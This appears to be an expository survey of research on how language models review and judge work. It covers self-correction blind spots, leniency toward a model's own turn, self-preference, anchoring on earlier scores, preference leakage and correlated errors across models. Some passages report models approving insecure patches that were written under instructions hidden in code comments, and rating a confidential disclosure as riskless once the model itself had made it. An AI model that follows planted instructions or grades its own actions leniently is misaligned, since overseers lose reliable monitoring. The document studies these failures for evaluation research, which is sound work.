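blind spot = 1 − accuracy after an error in its own turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's turn but only 28 of 100 in its own has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none.

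Training data seems to explain much of the difference. In the ordinary fine-tuning datasets that Tsui examined, the typical answer contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets produced by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, almost none of them mathematical, reduced its blind spot on mathematical tests by 76 per cent.

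Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent without any training. This raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7 to 90.2 per cent, almost matching the reasoning model R1. In two small models, Tsui also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the user's messages from the model's own. Shifting the activity towards the user pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn, even though the text stayed the same.

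These tests measure whether a model corrects itself without being asked. A review request already has some of the same effect as "Wait", so the 64.5 per cent blind spot does not mean that a reviewer in the same conversation would miss that share of errors.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. The action appeared either in the model's own turn or in a user's message in a new context. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in their own turn.

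The leniency mainly helped bad work. In one test, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated them from 0 to 10, and the researchers ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked. Models rating in a new context scored a working patch above a failing one 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when they rated in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89 per cent when they rated in the same turn as the patch. In another test, instructions hidden in the code's comments had led the model to write insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such patches when it was reviewing its own turn.

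A few ratings changed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 after disclosing them itself. Large changes in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model in a new context that it had written the work made little difference, so developers don't need to hide who wrote it. The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself and much weaker when researchers inserted another model's action into its turn. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a judge on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own work.

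### Review in a fresh session

If a model is lenient towards work in its own turn, it should review that work better in a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

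Song compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported an F1 of 28.6 per cent for fresh-context review and 24.6 per cent for review in the original session. It reported the difference as significant (p = 0.008), but the test used only the first of the three runs.

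Song later audited the records and excluded one run of same-session review. In that run, 92 per cent of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the model. The revised averages, in per cent, are as follows.

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
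| Same session | The work and the whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Second review in the same session | The work, the conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session's lead over a single same-session review shrank to 1.5 points, which is not significant (p = 0.26). The fresh session scored well above the same-session review in the first run (37.2 against 25.7) but below it in the second (25.0 against 28.6). The experiment used only 30 pieces of work, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

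The clearest surviving result is that a second review in the same session did worse than a review in a fresh session (p = 0.004) and showed no sign of improving on the first same-session review. Even this result has weaknesses. The two conditions did equally well in the third run, and many of the fresh-session reviews were in English while the same-session reviews were in Korean. A program matched findings to planted errors by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage.

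The experiment may also understate how much a fresh session helps a model find its natural mistakes. According to Song's logs, the model planted the errors in separate sessions rather than making them while producing the work. Khullar and colleagues found that models were much less lenient toward an action in their own turn when they had not actually produced it.

A second fresh review can find more errors but add many more false alarms. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude review the same 30 pieces once or twice, each time in a new session and in Korean. The second review raised recall from 53 to 62 per cent but lowered F1 from 37.6 to 26.3. On average, it found 0.43 new planted errors per piece and added 4.47 false alarms. These scores are higher than those in the first experiment because Song used a more lenient matching program.

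Song's scoring lowers precision when two reviewers report the same error. Without these duplicates, precision would still fall from about 34 to 24 per cent. Some of the reports counted as false alarms may also be real defects that nobody planted. A developer who can test each finding easily might accept ten doubtful reports to find one more real error, but a program that acts on every finding would make many needless changes.

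### Earlier scores in the judge's context

A second review in the same session starts with the first verdict in its context, which may influence the new one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) isolated part of this problem. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift numerical estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The researchers looked for a similar effect in eight models that scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5.

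Each model scored a text under three conditions: with no history, with a note that the text was a revision, and with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random and always below 4, the acceptance threshold. The researchers made 192,000 calls. Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with the full note than with no history.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate |
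|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | No clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (not significant) | No clear change |

Scores for code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, while scores for summaries, factual answers and creative writing each fell by about 0.3. This may be because code offers firmer evidence for a score, but the study had only five texts of each kind.

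The size of the earlier score sometimes hardly mattered. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing 5.0 with no history and about 4.4 with a note of an earlier score, whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. In that case, the note seems to have mainly signaled that the text had failed before. The note also included an attempt number, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the score alone.

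Lowering a rating after a poor earlier review can be reasonable if that review was sound, and the judges did not know that the scores were random. But a second judgement that borrows from the first adds less information than users may assume, and it can preserve a mistake.

In a test on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules, GPT-4.1 was less accurate when it was shown an incorrect earlier label. Of the messages that an older model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 per cent without seeing the old label and 11.3 per cent with it. For messages that the older model had classified correctly, adding a false earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent.

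An instruction to disregard the history prevented the loss of accuracy on the correctly classified messages, but it did not reduce the fall in GPT-4.1's score for a summary. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased that fall from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving the earlier verdict out of the context where the workflow allows it.

### What a fresh context cannot remove

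A new session removes earlier scores, past reviews and the sign that the model produced the work. The weights stay the same, and so do any gaps in the model's knowledge. Tsui's results for natural errors suggest that these gaps can be large. When models saw their own uncorrected mistakes in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. They may have been able to catch some of the others, but moving the mistakes to a user's message was not enough to make them do so.

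Song's records support the same conclusion. On average, 59.9 per cent of the planted errors found by either a same-session or a fresh-session review were found by both. The overlap between two fresh-session reviews was 52.2 per cent. Changing the context therefore had no clear effect on which errors the model found. Reviewers from other developers overlapped less with the fresh sessions.

In Self-Refine, an older example, the feedback prompt contained the request and the current answer but none of the earlier feedback, so it resembled a fresh-context review. ChatGPT still approved nearly all the mathematics answers. Suppose a model writes a median function that returns the upper middle element for lists of even length. A new session may find the error if the model had only overlooked such lists, but it will probably approve the function again if the model has learned that this element is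 the median. Even then, a test with a known answer would expose the error.

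## Do judges favour their own output?

Judging an answer in a new session removes the conversation that produced it, but the answer can still show signs of which model wrote it, such as typical phrases, layout or length. A judge shows self-preference if it tends to choose its own output over another of equal quality. Self-preference is hard to measure because other biases and real differences in quality can lead to the same verdicts.

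### Biases that affect any text

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish biases from ordinary errors. A judge makes an error when it misjudges an answer's quality, for example by accepting 7 as the square root of 36. It is biased if its verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant to the task while the answer's quality stays the same.

Position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the prompt, was strong in early judges. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), swapping the order of two texts changed GPT-4's choice 25 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5's 58 per cent and a small Llama 2 model's 89 per cent.

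In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias in five later models. When the two answers were identical, the share of verdicts for the first exceeded the share for the second by no more than 0.04. But identical answers make it easy to declare a tie. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used differing answers, and three newer models gave the same verdict in both orders only 80 to 87 per cent of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may reflect indecision between close answers. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

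Length bias is a preference for longer answers whatever their quality. Soumik paired 50 answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. Soumik also paired other answers, written in markdown (a simple format for headings and lists), with plain-prose versions of the same content. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie and score 0. A score of 0.44 could mean the judge chose the longer answer 64 per cent of the time and the shorter one 20 per cent.

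| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88 per cent of the time. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people preferred markdown 57 per cent of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o preferred it at least 73 per cent of the time.

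A judge's preference for a format can look like self-preference. If a model prefers markdown and also writes in it, it will choose its own formatted median function over a rival's plain one, but it would choose a rival's formatted version just as readily.

### Why a high self-win rate proves nothing

Suppose a strong model and a weak one each solve 100 programming problems, and the strong model's answer is better on 80 of them and the weak model's on the other 20. If the strong model is the judge and chooses its own answer 80 times, its 80 per cent self-win rate is not evidence of bias, because a perfect judge would do the same. If the weak model is the judge and chooses its own answer 50 times, it appears even-handed but has given itself 30 more wins than a perfect judge would.

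Panickssery and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because their models judged each other. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, and each then compared its own summaries with those of the other two and with summaries written by people. If two judges apply the same standards to the same pairs, the rates at which each prefers its own summaries should add up to 1. The sum was higher for every pair of models, so at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries. All three models favoured their own summaries most strongly when comparing them with those written by people.

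### Recognition or familiarity?

One possible cause is that models recognise their own writing. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of other authors 73.5 per cent of the time. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and 500 examples raised the models' accuracy above 90 per cent. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

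The researchers checked some other explanations. Fine-tuning might have made the models write better summaries, but judges did not generally prefer the new summaries to the old ones. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same correlation between recognising their own summaries and preferring them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary that was falsely labelled as theirs. There was no clear effect on the other set or with Llama 2. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference.

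Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a simpler cause, which is that judges prefer familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(token | preceding text))

If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, and if it gives every token 1/2, the perplexity is 2. A low value means the model could easily have written the text itself, so its own output usually has low perplexity.

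They first measured self-preference in eight models, using conversations in which people had chosen the better of two answers:

bias = P(judge chooses its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge chooses the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 had the largest bias. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, it agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5 per cent. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 42.5 per cent. The bias is the difference, 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.520. Part of this may come from harder comparisons, since GPT-4 usually won and the cases it lost may often have been close. Three of the older open models had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

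Most of the judges whose perplexities were available favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. For most of them, the preference was about as strong whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. A judge could therefore favour its own work without recognising it. But the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they could not test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

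Familiarity does not seem to fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge. Self-preference remained in this group, with a ratio of 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test, where 1 means no preference. It was stronger when the judge identified the text as its own, with a ratio of 1.88 on the coding test. Familiarity and self-recognition are hard to separate as causes, because a model may recognise its own writing by how familiar it is.

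### How much of the preference is justified?

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They used mathematics, general knowledge and programming problems, where they could check which answer was right. The models that solved more problems also judged more accurately and chose their own answers more often.

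Much of this preference was justified. In mathematics pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer, and Llama 3.3 70B was right 95 per cent of the time. On the other two tests, these models were right between 81 and 89 per cent of the time when they chose their own answers.

These figures are a poor measure of fairness, however, because a model that has the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs would score 95 per cent even if it always chose its own answer. Cases in which the judge's own answer is wrong are more informative. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86 per cent of those cases in mathematics and 73 per cent in general knowledge. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to favour their own answers more than weaker models did.

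Even this may not be favouritism, since a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to mark it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to compare that with the better answer. Self-preference is then only the excess:

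excess = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge votes for its own faulty median function over a correct one 50 per cent of the time. If it votes for another model's equally faulty function 45 per cent of the time, only 5 percentage points can be due to who wrote the function.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. The control accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 70B voted for its own wrong answers 28 per cent of the time, but its excess was −2 points.

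Some self-preference remained, mainly in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points in mathematics and 19 in general knowledge, although it gave only 20 wrong answers on the first test and 50 on the second. The control also removed less of the effect on open-ended tasks, such as translation and following instructions, than in mathematics. The open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the researchers, following *Beyond the Surface* (2025), let a majority of three other models decide which answer was better.

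The control reversed the result for the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47 to 49 per cent of the time, 18 to 23 percentage points less often than it voted for other models' inferior summaries. This result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

The control may also remove some real bias. If judges prefer familiar text, as Wataoka and colleagues argue, they will also favour another model's wrong answer when it reads like their own. The control would subtract that preference and leave only the bias specific to the judge's own output. For a developer comparing two models, the broader preference can matter just as much.

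### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold answer quality constant. Twenty models answered the same 100 prompts. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers as equal in quality if their averages differed by no more than 0.25.

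Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against others of equal quality. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model chose the same answer both times. The researchers also needed a baseline, so each model judged pairs written by two other models, with one answer designated in advance as the target. All three answers, including the judge's own, had to be of equal quality. The measure is

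bias = rate of choosing itself − rate of choosing the target among other models' answers

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1 per cent of its pairs and the target in 43.4 per cent of the baseline pairs. Its bias is 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. The table shows five of the models.

| Judge | Chose itself | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
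| Gemma 3 27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 0.236 | 0.388 | −0.152 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own output, nine favoured the output of other models, and three had a bias near zero. Self-preference is therefore not a general property of language models.

Capable judges were not reliably fair either. When two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, 13 models picked the better one at least 80 per cent of the time. Of these, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. DeepSeek-R1 picked the better answer only 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because it was trained to reason at length and the prompt required a single letter.

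The method uses scores from GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal in quality. If both undervalue something LongCat does well, LongCat may be right to prefer its own answers, but the method will still record a bias. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Yang and colleagues also had three experts group 1,000 answers by quality. On these deliberately difficult cases, the experts' groups and the automatic scores agreed on 79.8 per cent of pairs.

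Another limitation of the baseline is that it does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the judge's preferred style helps the target about as often as it hurts it. The baseline is therefore about half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever style it prefers. Subtracting it corrects for verdicts that depend on order, but not for a preference for markdown in a judge that writes markdown itself. Some of LongCat's 0.307 could therefore reflect a style preference like this.

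### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models that learned from its output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for inflated scores that arise when the judge is related to the model that generated the judged model's training data. The judge and the data generator may be the same model, one may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both may belong to the same model family.

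To test the first case, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned copies against each other.

The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same contests. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and Gemini gives that student 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. Gemini's student then gets 60 per cent from Gemini and 40 per cent from GPT-4o, so Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20 per cent above the average. The leakage score is the average of these two differences, here 20 per cent.

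| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both judges saw the same answers, so differences in student quality can't explain the high leakage scores. But one biased judge is enough to produce a high score, and every pair with a high score includes Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage towards their students when compared with each other, perhaps because their preferences are similar.

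Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, and it was greatest in the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up repeated surface features such as format. The judges also had difficulty recognising their students' answers, so familiarity is a more plausible explanation for the leakage than recognition.

This affects experiments in which one model both teaches and evaluates, such as Sharma and colleagues' comparison of AI feedback with AI demonstrations. Leakage is hard to rule out with commercial models because most developers don't disclose their training data. Judges may also favour models that merely behave like them, according to research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026).

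### Self-preference in repeated refinement

Self-preference can also mislead a model that revises its own work. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied repeated self-refinement in six model families, on three tasks and in four languages. The models' feedback was biased towards their own text, so they recorded improvements that had not occurred. Refinement made their writing more fluent, but it did not necessarily make translations more accurate or add more of the required concepts to sentences. Larger models were more resistant to this bias, and outside feedback reduced it considerably.

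The finding about larger models seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' result that stronger models favoured their own wrong answers more often. But that result covers only cases where the judge was wrong, and larger models are wrong less often.

### Prompts that reduce bias

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce self-preference by splitting the judgement into parts. The judge compared the answers separately on five qualities, including relevance and accuracy, and the answer that won on most of them won overall. This makes it harder for one attractive feature, such as a familiar layout, to determine the result. Across four models with a high bias, the average bias fell by 31.5 per cent. LongCat's fell by 69.9 per cent, so the other three must have improved much less.

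Results are mixed on whether reasoning before giving a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length chose them least often. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit when they applied the control for other models' wrong answers, and the Qwen models' self-preference tended to rise. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes slightly increased the bias.

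Other prompts target biases that affect any text. Soumik combined written reasoning, scores on five criteria and a second call with the answers swapped. On 400 comparisons that people had already judged, this raised agreement with the human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to about 70 per cent. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were smaller and not significant. Some of the improvement may come from ties, because the method returns a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders disagree, and this counts as correct if people also called the pair a tie.

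Yin and colleagues tested two simpler methods on seven biases, including position, length and false signs of authority. They either warned the judge about the bias in advance or asked it to look for the bias in its first verdict and then decide again. The second method improved results for 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. It raised the accuracy of Gemma 4, a small open model, from 76 to 92 per cent on the length test. The warning worked better against invented citations, where it raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79 to 91 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the second method.

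The citation test probably overstates how well both methods work. Only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge that began penalising every citation would score higher, even though it might then reject well-sourced answers elsewhere.

The seven biases did not include self-preference. In the closest test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same first verdicts twice, once described as its own and once as another model's, and its accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points. Khullar and colleagues also found that naming the author made little difference in a new context. If self-preference comes mostly from familiar text, hiding the author's name will not remove it.

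## Does a judge from another model family catch more?

Some judges favour text that resembles their own, so an obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family. A family is a group of models that share a design and much of their training, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen3. A judge from another family may have different habits and different gaps in its knowledge. It may also be a stronger or weaker judge overall, and in most experiments it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of changing families.

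### Judging within and across families

Lu and colleagues, who introduced verifier gain, tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the main comparison, 21 of these models judged their own answers, answers from other models in their family, and answers from other families. The nine benchmarks covered Sudoku, the logic puzzle 3-SAT, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense, and three tests of academic knowledge. Each judge read the question and the answer, reasoned in writing, and finished with "correct" or "incorrect".

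Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from their own family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. The difference came mainly from false positives. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers that they or their relatives had written, but slightly fewer of the wrong answers from other families. Better solvers therefore gained no more from judging themselves than weaker ones did.

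Some of this pattern may come from the strength of the generators and not from whether they share a family with the judge. When a strong model judges its own answers, the generator is always strong, but when it judges other families, many of the generators are weak. Suppose a judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60 per cent of the time, accuracy among the accepted answers is 22 points higher than that, but if the generator is right 90 per cent of the time, the gain is only 6 points. Zhou and colleagues also found in *Variation in Verification* that strong generators' errors are harder to detect. A cleaner test would keep the generator fixed and change only the judge.

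The study also doesn't group models into "families" by developer. It counts Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba made both. It also separates the versions of a model before and after post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. In all, 17 of the 21 models in the main comparison are Qwen models or descend from them. The results are therefore better evidence about judges with different later training than about judges from different companies.

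Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly for 12 of the models. They turned each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how closely each generator's solutions matched each judge's. Judges accepted more wrong answers when the match was closer. Across families, the gain fell significantly as similarity rose, but within families the gains were too small to show a clear trend. The cross-family result held when they instead measured similarity by the probability that the judge assigned to the generator's text.

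This correlation has two possible explanations. A judge may accept flawed reasoning more readily when it resembles its own. Or the judge and the generator may make the same mistake, which makes their solutions similar and leads the judge to accept the wrong answer. A judge that writes in a different style but makes the same mistake would help only in the first case.

### Reasoning training and the type of task

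Post-training made Qwen models worse at judging their own answers but better at judging those from other model families. Lu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this stage, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Average accuracy as generators rose by 8.2 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 per cent for Qwen3. When judging their own answers, the trained models rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and the gain from judging fell. The gain from judging other families' answers rose, especially for Qwen3.

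Lu and colleagues' proposed explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check finds little more. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2 per cent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This would also explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older models without post-training, found that self-judging gains grew with scale.

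Searching for phrases is a rough measure, since a model can write "wait" without finding a mistake. The gain may also be lower because the trained models are more accurate, which leaves a judge fewer errors to remove. This can't be the whole explanation, because the false positive rate also rose.

The gains from judging also depended on the type of task. They were largest on Sudoku, 3-SAT and the two mathematics tests, and smaller on common sense and academic knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. They were also smaller on matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the fact that checking a product means doing the multiplication again. Faster randomized checks exist for large matrices, but they save little work on the 4-by-4 matrices in this test.

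Models judged more accurately on tasks they solved more accurately. When a different model judged, whether from the same family or another, the gain was also larger on easier tasks. Self-judging added little on any task, and its gain was not larger on easier ones. Lu and colleagues advise developers to choose a judge whose solutions differ from the generator's, and not to rely on a strong reasoning model to verify its own answers.

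### Why a different developer may make the same errors

Models from different companies may share errors because they learn from overlapping text, and some also learn from another model's output, as Nemotron 3 Super did from Qwen's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared errors in more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

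| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low bar, because wrong options are not equally tempting. If a question asks for the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the option 3 will attract more wrong answers than the option 40, even among models that have nothing in common. Still, the agreement matters to anyone who uses one model to judge another. Many judges solve the question themselves and accept only answers that match their own. For such a judge,

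false positive rate = P(judge is wrong, given that the generator is wrong) × P(both give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

Suppose the judge also gets half of the generator's failed questions wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those shared failures, the false positive rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. If they do so in only a third, it is 17 per cent. For a generator that is right 60 per cent of the time and a judge that accepts 90 per cent of its correct answers, the accuracy of accepted answers would be 82 per cent in the first case and 89 per cent in the second.

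Kim and colleagues estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributed to how often they agreed. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, regardless of who developed them. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 points, sharing a base architecture added 8, and the same increase in accuracy added 5. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

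The researchers then used each of several strong models as the answer key for the others. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was often largest for models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models, because an answer key marks correct answers as wrong wherever the key itself is wrong. In the example above with a 30 per cent false positive rate, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong answers out of 100, so the generator appears to be right 66 per cent of the time instead of 60.

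Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with k options,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

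The first term is the chance that two independent models are both right, and the second is the chance that they pick the same wrong option at random. Observed agreement uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as more similar than their final choices would suggest. CAPA is 0 if the models agree no more than their accuracies imply and 1 if they always agree.

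Suppose two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.65. If they actually agree on 80 per cent of the questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.42. CAPA adjusts for expected agreement because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so self-preference extends to other developers' models. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities rose. This makes choosing a judge harder, because a developer with a strong generator usually wants a strong judge, and strong models are the most likely to share errors.

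Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a large model learns from labels written by a smaller one and then outperforms it. Goel and colleagues found that the large model improved more when the two were less alike, which suggests that the smaller model passed on knowledge the large one lacked.

### Are some questions simply hard?

Two models might fail on the same questions because some questions are hard for every model. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, which two models each get right 90 per cent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they each get right 30 per cent of the time. Both models have an overall accuracy of 60 per cent, so if we ignore difficulty, we expect both to fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of the questions. But if only difficulty connects their errors, they both fail on 1 per cent of the easy questions and 49 per cent of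 the hard ones, or 25 per cent overall. CAPA doesn't correct for this, because it uses only overall accuracy.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that question difficulty explains most of the apparent similarity between models. On 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498. After adjusting for each question's difficulty, the median correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018. These are different statistics and can't be compared directly, but a correlation near zero suggests that models' errors have little in common beyond the effect of difficulty.

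The adjustment comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A common version is

P(model j answers question i correctly) = Φ(aᵢ · θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Subtracting this probability from the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, leaves the part that ability and difficulty don't explain. If two models' remainders are correlated, the models still fail together more often than the formula predicts.

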